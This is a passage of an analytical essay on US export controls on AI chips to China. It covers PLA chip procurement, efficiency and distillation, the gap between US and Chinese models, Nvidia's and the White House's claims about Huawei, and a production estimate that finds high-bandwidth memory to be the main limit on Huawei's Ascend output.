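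The same records contain evidence that the controls disrupted purchasing. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which does research for the PLA's cyber force, had to relist some tenders after suppliers failed to fill them. Other buyers lowered their specifications. Costello told the newspaper that the restrictions slowed the military and that it took about a year to adapt.

### Whether the military needs many chips

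The numbers of chips in these documents are small. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to run models of up to 70 billion parameters for research on radar and infrared signatures. At two bytes per parameter, the largest of those models takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s. Export controls cannot reliably keep 16 chips out of a country the size of China.

Nvidia draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, so the PLA can't be relying on the few it has asked for. He said China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, "with millions to spare". Many of the requests McFaul and Bresnick read do require Chinese technology, but the PLA's continued requests for Nvidia chips suggest that it has some use for them.

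Supporters of the controls reply that running a model takes few chips, but training a leading one takes thousands. The controls can therefore hold back the Chinese military by holding back the civilian companies that supply its models. CSET concluded on these grounds that looser controls would help the PLA develop and use AI.

That reply is sound, but it makes the security case depend on how much a better language model helps an army, and the evidence on that is thin. The procurement documents list what the PLA wants to buy, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that they can't tell from them how far the PLA has adopted AI or how many American chips it uses. Many requests are for small sums on short timelines, which suggests the PLA is experimenting more than equipping a force. The PLA can also use foreign models whose developers have published the parameters, including American ones.

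Bresnick argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that some military uses, such as recognising objects in images, don't necessarily need advanced chips, and that stricter controls would not endanger China's military AI plans "across the board". Combining data from many sensors, running large language models and advising commanders need much more computing power, and Bresnick expects the controls to affect these uses. He calls the controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time. The value of the delay depends on how the Pentagon uses it, for instance whether it learns to hide its forces from AI-assisted surveillance.

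### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Many people took this as proof that export controls were futile.

The figure covers only the final training run, not experiments, salaries or the purchase of the chips. One consultancy estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.6 billion on chips. DeepSeek said it had used H800s, which the 2022 controls did not cover, and several of its methods make the most of those chips' slow links. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* therefore treats DeepSeek's success largely as a delayed result of the gap in the first controls.

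Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more inventive. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that researchers short of computing power come up with "extremely smart algorithms" (Fortune, 2026). The China specialist Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that American companies also pursue efficiency, but that it is more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, and American companies can use them on many more chips. Both sides then get more from their chips, and the ratio of their effective computing power stays roughly the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that companies put such savings into training smarter models instead of spending less.

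A rough calculation shows what this means for the length of the American lead. CSIS cites estimates by Epoch AI that algorithms improve about threefold a year and that the computing power available to developers grows 4.6-fold, which together make 13.8-fold. Suppose that American developers have 7.2 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, the ratio of 72 percent to 10 percent, and that both groups improve at this rate. The Chinese would then reach the present American level after *t* years, where

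13.8ᵗ = 7.2

This gives *t* = ln 7.2 ÷ ln 13.8, or about nine months. If China's stock of chips stopped growing and only its algorithms improved, the same step would take about 22 months, and the American lead would keep widening. The calculation shows how a sevenfold shortage of computing power can produce a delay of less than a year, though the exact numbers mean little because national totals are a poor stand-in for what one company can use.

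Whether efficiency defeats the controls therefore depends on which danger matters most. If the danger is a fixed level of ability, such as a model good enough to find serious flaws in software, China will eventually reach it and the controls can only delay that. If relative strength matters more, a lasting sevenfold advantage is valuable however efficient both sides become.

### Distillation

A developer can also catch up through distillation, which means sending a stronger model a very large number of questions and training its own model to produce similar answers. This avoids much of the costly trial and error that the leading developer needed to teach its model to reason or write software. The follower still has to train a large underlying model and needs chips to run it.

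Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that appeared to come from distillation campaigns, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI among those responsible. Anthropic competes with these companies. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model's performance came from distillation. Chan describes distillation as another way for Chinese developers to cope with limited computing power.

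Distillation is a real weakness in the second step of the argument, because export controls on chips don't stop anyone from asking a chatbot questions. But developers who rely on distillation depend on the leading developers, who can try to block them. One person who spoke about Z.AI's delay described the American safeguards as increasingly effective. 陳威睿 notes that Moonshot has reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta, where data is easier to get. If the safeguards hold, chips will matter more to Chinese developers than they did in 2025. Otherwise, Chinese companies can keep making up for part of their chip shortage by distilling models trained with American computing power.

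### What the gap between models can show

Critics often argue that the controls have failed because Chinese models trail American ones by only months. Every model that led Epoch AI's index of ability, which combines many tests, from 2023 to about the start of 2026 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were an average of four months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is a rough guide to China's position.

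The gap looked small again on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. On 35 tests that Moonshot chose and published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Developers tend to publish the tests that suit them, and American companies have since released stronger models. Liang, who builds such models, gave an estimate of six to 18 months, which is less favourable to China than any of these averages. Together, the measurements from 2026 suggest a lag of between four and 18 months.

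This evidence can't show whether the controls worked, because we don't know how Chinese companies would have done if they could have bought whatever chips they wanted. They might have caught up, in which case a seven-month gap is a success for the controls. Or they might have been seven months behind anyway because they lacked money or experience.

It also reflects past policy more than present policy. Chinese developers have trained on chips bought before the controls, on the A800s and H800s they could buy legally for a year, and on smuggled and rented chips. A model released in 2026 may depend as much on those chips as on any that the 2026 rules allow. Test scores also don't measure how many people a company can serve or how many experiments it can run, and DeepSeek had that kind of trouble with V4-Pro. The index covers only public models, so it misses any that a company keeps for its own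 use.

A better test would compare the same developer before and after it loses access to chips. The remote-access rule may provide one in 2027, if BIS enforces it and the developers' other sources don't change much.

### Retaliation and the risk of conflict

China can also withhold exports. It dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, missiles and many kinds of machinery. In December 2024, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls, China banned exports to America of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are not rare earths but also have military uses. In October 2025 it announced a sweeping licensing system for rare earths, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those on it. The two governments suspended these two measures after Trump met President Xi Jinping at the end of October.

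The threat seems to have worked. Bresnick writes that China's rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into a détente on technology, and fears that the administration is giving up a long-term advantage for short-term calm. But chip controls were only one of China's grievances. Its first major restrictions on rare earths, in April 2025, were a response to American tariffs, so selling H200s would not remove the danger while the two countries have other disputes. The détente also did not stop BIS from issuing the remote-access rule in November 2026.

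Some critics also argue that the controls make war more likely. A government that believes a rival is trying to keep it permanently weak has less reason to be patient. TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and the more the United States cuts China off from those factories, the less China would lose if a war destroyed them. China still seems to have a great deal to lose, however. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors, which include many ordinary chips that the controls don't cover. The critics' argument is plausible but very hard to test, and loosening the controls carries a risk too. Bresnick warns that military systems that use AI to advise commanders, combined with AI-made fakes, could lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation, and more chips would make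 it easier for the PLA to build such systems.

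## The argument that Huawei could fill the gap

The case for the controls assumes that they leave China with fewer AI chips than it would otherwise have. Nvidia and some Trump administration officials dispute this. They argue that Huawei and other foreign rivals can make up the difference, so American companies are giving up sales for nothing.

### How the claim reached the White House

Jensen Huang made most of the early statements. In April 2025, the month the government blocked the H20, he told reporters in Washington that China was "right behind us" in AI and called Huawei one of the most formidable technology companies in the world. In May he called the export controls a failure. In Beijing in July, he said that anyone who discounted Huawei or Chinese manufacturing was "deeply naive".

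Huang's best-known remark came in an interview on the BG2 podcast, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed under the date of 26 September. Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us* quotes it: "They're nanoseconds behind us. And so we've got to go compete." Huang was probably talking about chips, because just before this he mocked the idea that China could never build AI chips or couldn't manufacture, in sentences that appear in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Windows Central took him to be talking about Chinese AI in general. The remark is very hard to test because he gave no number of chips, date or product.

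In July 2025, as the government prepared to let the H20 back into China, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used the claim to argue for selling older chips there while withholding the newest ones. He said the sales would deprive Huawei of a captive home market, which it could otherwise use to grow and then compete abroad. Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) describes the H200 decision that December as part of the same effort to make Huawei compete with American chips at home.

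### The assessment of December 2025

When Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December, he said the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing, according to TechRadar's *Is the US afraid of Huawei?* A day later, Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) gave a different reason. Trump had reportedly concluded that the sales carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. Officials had considered options from selling China no AI chips to selling it every kind to overwhelm Huawei.

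Bloomberg attributed all this to one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. The same person said officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, and had concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. That estimate was far above others of the time. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* compared it with reports that Huawei planned to make 600,000.

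Kush Desai, a spokesman, was the only White House official who spoke on the record. He told Bloomberg that the administration was committed to "the dominance of the American tech stack" without compromising national security, but neither confirmed nor denied the findings about Huawei. Tom's Hardware later credited the account of those findings to "sources", although it came from one person, which made it look better supported than it was.

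The story is reasonable evidence that some officials believed Huawei was catching up, but weak evidence of what Huawei's suppliers could make. The White House has not published the assessment, and the unnamed person did not explain how officials arrived at the figure of a few million.

The policy doesn't fit the findings very well either. If CloudMatrix matched the NVL72, that was a reason to sell China the NVL72's Blackwell chips too, yet Trump continued to withhold them. The January 2026 rule also limited H200 exports to half the volume Nvidia had shipped to American customers. The limit may be meant to protect American buyers, but it makes little sense as a security measure if Huawei can supply whatever Nvidia does not. The administration seems to have believed the supply argument only in part, or to have had other reasons for the sale.

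### The argument step by step

Neither Huang nor Sacks set out the supply argument in full, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Huawei and other foreign rivals can make enough AI chips.
2. Those chips are good enough for the work that American chips would do.
3. The buyers that the United States refuses can get them.
4. The controls therefore deny those buyers little.
5. Selling them American chips therefore costs little in security, and wins revenue and market share.

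If Huawei's chips are plentiful, good enough and available to the buyers, the controls deny little. But the claims about quantity and quality are connected. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by wiring more of them together, so each system that matches one of Nvidia's uses a large number of chips. Two million 910Cs would fill only about 5,200 CloudMatrix systems. If CloudMatrix is cited as proof of quality, Huawei's output therefore has to be counted in systems as well as in chips.

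Whether buyers can get the chips also depends on who they are. McGuire, who opposed the H200 decision, told ChinaTalk that Huawei would have to fill its home market before it could compete abroad. Huawei might therefore supply a favoured company in Shenzhen while a buyer in another country, or a less favoured Chinese one, went without.

The conclusion that selling does little harm also depends on an assumption about how American sales affect Huawei. Suppose that Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power in a year. If Huawei can supply all 100 but the companies buy 30 from Nvidia instead, China gains no computing power and Huawei, its leading chip company, loses 30 percent of its sales. This is the kind of result Sacks hoped for.

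Now suppose that Huawei can supply only 40 units. The companies buy all 40 and add 30 from Nvidia, for a total of 70. China has 75 percent more computing power than it would have had without the American chips. The same Nvidia sale that was harmless when Huawei had plenty of chips now harms US security, and it takes no business from Huawei, which still sells everything it makes.

The argument therefore depends on an unstated assumption that American chips displace Huawei's chips instead of adding to them. That can be true only if Huawei can make more chips than it would sell with Nvidia in the market. Even then, the Chinese government could protect Huawei by telling companies to buy its chips. Sacks acknowledged something like this on 12 December, four days after Trump's announcement. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, citing news reports, and he was no longer sure that the approach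 would work.

Some supporters of sales make an argument about software instead. Most AI developers write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, and Huawei offers a rival called CANN. Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips have less reason to learn CANN or fix its faults. Huang made a broader version of this argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026. According to The Transcript Desk's summary, *Jensen Huang*, he argued that American policy risks conceding developers and technical standards to China.

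The software argument could be right even if Huawei is short of chips. But in that case American sales add to China's computing power, and the United States has to decide whether the later commercial advantage justifies adding to it now. The argument also fits poorly with the claim that Huawei has already caught up. If Huawei still needs a protected market to become a strong competitor, the controls are probably denying China computing power now.

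McGuire accepts much of the supply argument's logic but rejects the argument because he thinks Huawei can't make nearly enough chips. He told ChinaTalk that if China could meet its own demand for AI computing with domestic chips, "it would be a different conversation", and that the government should then think about what American companies could sell there.

### The test in American export law

American export rules contain a procedure for judging claims of this kind, called a foreign-availability assessment. Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS enforces, sets three conditions for a foreign substitute to count:

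- It must be of comparable quality to the American item, judged by such things as function, technological approach, performance and service life.
- It must be available in fact, meaning that the country can make it at home or get it from another foreign source.
- It must exist in sufficient quantity to make the American control ineffective.

For countries such as China, the regulations define a sufficient quantity of a foreign product as enough that American exports would not contribute significantly to the country's military potential. Huawei may find it much easier to meet this standard than to supply the whole Chinese market. The PLA's procurement requests are often for a few dozen chips or fewer, which Huawei can surely provide. Nvidia's spokesman came close to making this argument when he told The New York Times that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military.

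Supporters of the controls believe that the PLA's strength depends on models that civilian companies train. If they are right, Huawei would have to supply enough chips to train and run leading models, and meeting the military's needs would be almost as hard as meeting the commercial market's.

An exporter can request an assessment by submitting evidence. If the Commerce Department finds that a foreign substitute meets the conditions, it normally lifts the licence requirement, although the president can keep it in place on national-security grounds. In 2014, for example, the chip industry association SEMI argued that a Chinese manufacturer could already supply Chinese companies with comparable plasma etching machines, which cut patterns into the layers of a chip. The department agreed in February 2015 and dropped the control. It has since restricted some advanced etching machines again.

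The Commerce Department does not appear to have published any such finding for AI chips. Nvidia probably could not have required one, because part 768 covers items that BIS controls for "national security", a formal category in the rules, and BIS restricts AI chips under another category, "regional stability". The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 says that controls the United States imposes alone on widely available goods tend to be less effective, but it does not oblige the government to lift them.

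Trump could approve the H200 without a formal finding about Huawei because BIS changed only its review policy. A formal assessment would have required the Commerce Department to define "comparable" and "sufficient" and weigh evidence against those definitions. The press account of the White House assessment included no such definitions or weighing of evidence against them.

### Moolenaar's request for the evidence

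The House Select Committee on China (2025) tried to find out what the assessment was based on. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 December, its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, quoted Bloomberg's account and requested a briefing by 15 January 2026 on "the evidence and analysis underlying the H200 decision".

Moolenaar objected mainly that comparing one Huawei machine with one Nvidia machine leaves out aggregate compute, which he called the most decisive factor in advanced AI. He wrote that CloudMatrix came out ahead only by using more than five times as many chips, and that Huawei had relied on parts from Taiwan and South Korea to make them. He thought it far from clear that China could produce the 910C in large numbers by itself, "or even at all". He feared that the decision would give China millions of chips generations ahead of its own.

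In the letter, Moolenaar credits Trump's own export controls with securing the American lead, and he asks for a briefing without demanding that the president reverse the decision. BIS put the H200 rule into effect on 15 January, the day of his deadline. Neither Lutnick's department nor the committee seems to have published an answer. Officials may have briefed Moolenaar privately, but the evidence for "a few million" chips has not become public.

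One of the letter's own claims is poorly supported. Moolenaar wrote that Huawei had been "quick to argue" that the 910C was a genuine competitor to Nvidia's chips, but his footnote cites a June 2025 Reuters report about Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei. According to its headline, Ren had said that the United States was exaggerating Huawei's achievements. Ren was more modest about Huawei's individual chips than Nvidia's chief executive was. He told the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that they were still a generation behind American ones and that Huawei made up the difference by connecting many of them.

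### Whether Huang misled the public

Within days of Huang's "nanoseconds" remark, ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, called it "patently false" and said that Huang knew it. He reasoned that Nvidia's engineers must have taken Huawei's chips apart and seen how they compared. McGuire agreed that the remark was false. But Schneider was inferring what Huang knew, and a figure of speech about nanoseconds is a poor basis for accusing Huang of lying.

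Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made a more serious accusation at the hearing of 3 December 2026. The full text is in YubaNet's *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). To justify selling chips to China, she said, Huang had repeatedly lied to the American people and to investors, and "perhaps lied to government regulators". She accused him of lying about three things that bear on the controls:

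- He had insisted that there was no need to worry about the Chinese military getting American chips.
- He had said there was no evidence of smuggling, even after newspapers had reported it.
- He had said he "counted every one" of the chips held by Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, though some had reportedly turned up in a data-centre project in Shanghai.

Warren also said that Huang had lied about a personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, but told the committee that this was not the main question. None of her accusations concerned how many chips Huawei can make, though the one about the military came closest. Mollman reports that Huang defended Nvidia's position that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology. This is more plausible if China has plenty of its own chips, but the procurement records that WireScreen collected show that military buyers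 asked for Nvidia chips by name for years.

Huang told Warren that what he had said about Megaspeed "was not a lie" and that he believed the company had not diverted chips to China. He also told the committee, "I made statements that were truthful," according to Bell (2026) in *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. But he changed his position on smuggling in general, publicly acknowledging for the first time that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

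Huang had reason to be less categorical in some of his earlier assurances about chip diversion. He testified that he first learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, after Nvidia's inspectors got the impression that the company didn't want them to look at some boxes in its data centres. An investigation doesn't prove diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

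After the hearing, Warren told a reporter that Huang had "demonstrably lied to Congress" and that she would start asking other committee members about referring him to the Justice Department, according to Inquisitr's *Warren to begin seeking criminal referral of Jensen Huang for alleged perjury* (2026). A prosecutor would have to show that Huang did not believe something he said under oath, which is much harder than showing that he was mistaken. His caution under oath would make this harder still. In nearly 12 hours of House questioning two days earlier, he mostly answered that he did not recall or did not know, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026).

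In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his prepared text for the Senate, Huang (2026) argued that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers than anyone else. He didn't mention Huawei, and his case for selling abroad doesn't depend on Huawei having nearly caught up.

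### What each side stands to gain

Nvidia benefits if officials believe that Huawei is strong, and McGuire thinks American policy gave companies more reason to encourage that belief. He told ChinaTalk that they had little to gain from praising Chinese chips when the government refused to license any chip above a fixed limit. Once officials began to allow sales of chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones, he said, companies had a "perverse" incentive to exaggerate both the quality of Chinese chips and the number China could make.

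Nvidia has the opposite incentive with investors. Schneider pointed out that its value, then about $4 trillion, rests on the belief that nobody else can match its products. The two messages don't necessarily conflict, since Nvidia could lead the world and still face a rival good enough to hold the Chinese market. Nvidia has named Huawei as a competitor in its annual reports since February 2024, and a company can face legal action if it misleads investors there. The reports are better evidence that Nvidia takes Huawei seriously than a podcast is, but they don't show how many chips Huawei can make.

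Huawei wants customers and the Chinese government to have confidence in its chips, and in September 2025 it published plans for new ones over the next several years. But it also has reason to make US officials think it is weaker than it is, because they might respond to its progress with more restrictions. Ren made his modest remarks a month after BIS warned companies around the world about using Ascend chips, so his remarks are less reliable than an ordinary admission of weakness would be.

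Officials have interests too. Whoever described the White House assessment to Bloomberg was explaining a controversial decision in the way most likely to make it look safe. Warren suggested a financial motive, saying that Huang had donated $1 million to Trump's inauguration and paid another million to dine with him, that Nvidia had pledged $25 million for the White House ballroom, and that Trump apparently still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. She offered no evidence in her statement that any of this had changed the decision. The Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make only about 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and it had a reason to prefer a low number, which would suggest that its controls were working.

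The critics aren't neutral either. McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, when the government was building up the controls. Warren wants Congress to pass new limits on chip sales and is about to take control of the Banking Committee, according to Curi (2026), in *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment*. But readers can rework McGuire's estimate, which they can't do with the White House's "few million". He starts from the plans that Huawei and Nvidia have published and states his assumptions about yields and about how much factory capacity goes to AI chips, so anyone who thinks he is too pessimistic about Huawei can change an assumption and recalculate.

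## What limits the number of AI chips China can make

The White House reportedly estimated that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026. That estimate can be checked by calculating how many chips Huawei's supplies would allow. The scarcest input limits output, and in 2026 that was memory, much of which Huawei got from abroad.

### The production formula

Over any period, the number of finished chips is

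finished chips = P × the smaller of (W × D × Y ÷ d) and (M ÷ m)

- W: wafers that the foundry processes for the chip
- D: processor dies that fit on a wafer
- Y: yield, the share of those dies that work
- d: processor dies in each chip
- M: memory stacks available
- m: memory stacks in each chip
- P: share of chips that still work after packaging

The 910C has two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI, and roughly 80 of these dies fit on a wafer. The chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, which takes eight 16-gigabyte stacks of the kind Huawei stockpiled. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the chips survive packaging.

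Suppose a foundry processes 100,000 wafers for the 910C and 30 percent of the dies work. Huawei then has 2.4 million good dies, enough for 1.2 million chips. If it has only 4 million memory stacks, it can assemble 500,000 chips, of which 400,000 work. The other 1.4 million dies go into storage, and doubling the number of wafers would add more unused dies without increasing the number of chips.

The formula leaves out production time, which matters when output is growing. According to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware, an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished package, compared with about three for similar products at TSMC. A wafer that SMIC starts in May therefore doesn't become a usable chip until around the following January.

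### Processor dies from SMIC

SMIC was still China's only foundry with a 7-nanometre-class process in August 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). The best public estimate of its capacity at 7 nanometres and below comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and describes these figures as conservative.

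Ascend dies get only a small part of SMIC's advanced capacity. Phone processors are much smaller, so a larger share of them work, and SMIC has found them better business. Even so, Patel and colleagues argued that a single-digit percentage of that capacity could yield more than a million Ascend dies. Five percent of 60,000 wafers a month is 36,000 wafers a year, which have room for about 2.9 million dies, so the claim holds if at least 35 percent of them work. They also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month". That can't be right for the 910C, because only about 1.6 million of its dies would fit on that many wafers, before any losses.

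SMIC doesn't publish its yields. ChoZan's *China AI Chips* gives a range of 20 to 40 percent at 7 nanometres, but ChoZan is a marketing consultancy and a weak source for a number this important. Epoch AI offers a way to check it. If flaws fall evenly across a wafer, yield drops exponentially as dies get larger:

Y = e^(−flaws per square centimetre × die area)

Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone processors work, which implies about 0.26 flaws per square centimetre. At that rate, 18 percent of the 910C's dies would work. For dies of 400 square millimetres, about the size of the two in Huawei's newer Ascend 950, 35 percent would work. Both results are close to ChoZan's range, but they depend on Epoch AI's assumption about the phone processors.

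The Ascend 950's smaller die greatly increases the number of chips Huawei can make from each wafer. A wafer of 910C dies would yield about 14 working dies, enough for seven chips. A wafer of Ascend 950 dies holds about 143, of which 50 would work, enough for 25 chips. Each 950 contains less silicon than a 910C, but Huawei still gets about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

SMIC has trouble raising its yields partly because it has no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier, and export controls keep the machines out of China. EUV machines project circuit patterns onto a wafer using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while SMIC's older machines use 193-nanometre light. To make lines too fine for these machines to print in one pass, SMIC splits the pattern of one layer into several and prints them in turn, a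 technique called multipatterning. Each extra pass takes machine time and may be slightly misaligned with the others, so SMIC produces fewer wafers, with more faulty dies on each.

SMIC has got further without EUV lithography than many people expected. Shilov (2026), in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*, reports that SMIC's newest process, N+3, packs transistors about as densely as TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. But N+3 is slower and less efficient than modern processes. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that a teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor also found better density but poor efficiency. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to be only 20 percent denser, and doesn't expect anything finer than a 5-nanometre equivalent before the end of the decade.

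Many other companies want the same wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, called SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. Cambricon, one of Huawei's main Chinese rivals, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, which Tom's Hardware thought would force SMIC to take wafers from other important customers. SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure includes its much larger business in older kinds of chip. A small designer may well be short of wafers while Huawei, the favoured customer, is short of memory.

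Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues reported that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, after buying almost none two years earlier. They thought that factories they believed Huawei owned could together outproduce SMIC in 2026. That doesn't seem to have happened, since James still described SMIC as the country's only 7-nanometre-class foundry that August. A large factory with no experience at this node usually needs time to reach a decent yield, so these plants will probably matter more from 2027 onward.

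### The die bank from Taiwan

Most of the Ascend chips that Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025 are weak evidence of what SMIC can produce, because Huawei had a large stock of dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei received more than 2.9 million of these dies in breach of the export controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei spent roughly $500 million on TSMC dies through a company called Sophgo.

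These figures are consistent. At about $10,000 per wafer, Huawei would have bought about 50,000 wafers, which have room for 4 million dies. A yield of a little over 70 percent would then give 2.9 million working dies. At the 18 percent yield calculated above for dies of this size, SMIC would need about 200,000 wafers to make the same number, which is more than four months of its entire advanced output at the late-2025 rate.

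SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were the dual-die 910C. The chips from both years contain roughly 2 million dies in total. The die bank could have supplied all of them, even after packaging losses, though SMIC made some.

Teardowns support this account. The analysis firm TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C and found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. We can't tell from these samples what share of all 910Cs have foreign parts, but Huawei was evidently still using them in its best chip well after the controls that should have prevented this took effect.

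Patel and colleagues expected the die bank to run out by about mid-2026. They didn't expect this to hurt Huawei much, because they thought SMIC could by then make as many dies as Huawei had memory for.

### The memory shortage

China stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) just before US restrictions barred it from buying more. The United States announced the restrictions on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung sent China 7 million stacks that month and 11.4 million in all, according to Patel and colleagues. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million.

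Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile of 13 million is enough for 1.6 million chips. The main Chinese supplier, CXMT, was just starting to make HBM, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that it would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, although 300,000 would need 2.4 million stacks. Those chip counts are before packaging losses. At Epoch AI's packaging yield of 80 percent, the stockpile would make 1.3 million working chips and CXMT's forecast output would make 200,000.

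They also estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for every processor die Chinese factories could produce. On this forecast, the memory shortage would reduce China's potential output by more than 90%.

The same arithmetic undermines the White House's figure. "A few million" 910Cs means at least 2 million, which need 16 million memory stacks, or 20 million with packaging losses. The entire foreign stockpile plus forecast domestic production comes to 15 million, and Huawei had already used much of the stockpile by December 2025. To make even 2 million chips, Huawei would have needed to smuggle in a huge amount of memory. Officials may have based the estimate on the supply of processor dies, which made a few million chips a reasonable forecast.

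In trade talks in 2025, the Chinese government asked the United States to relax the controls on HBM, according to Patel and colleagues, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC. This also suggests that HBM is the main limit on China's chip production, since a government making only one request will usually ask for what it needs most.

### How the forecast turned out in 2026

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascend AI chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign memory. Epoch AI's middle estimate is 1.5 million, which breaks down by source of memory as follows.

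| Chip | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Half of the total comes from the 950PR, which avoids the memory shortage. It has the same processor dies as the 950DT, but Epoch AI thinks its memory is close to LPDDR, the kind used in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in quantity. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little reading from memory, so slower memory matters less than when the model writes its answer.

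The stockpile also lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, and used about 7.6 million by the end of 2025. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 working 910Cs. Memory smuggled in during 2025 accounts for the other 150,000, though Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimates highly speculative.

China made no more HBM than forecast, and perhaps less. The 240,000 chips in the table are close to the predicted 250,000 to 300,000, but a 950DT needs only four stacks of HBM, while a 910C needs eight. Allowing for packaging losses, the 240,000 chips used about 1.2 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's output and all of the small output of XMC, another Chinese maker, which puts the national total at about 1.5 million stacks, compared with the forecast of 2 million.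 Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* reported that Bloomberg's sources also expected memory shortages to limit the year's production of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands.

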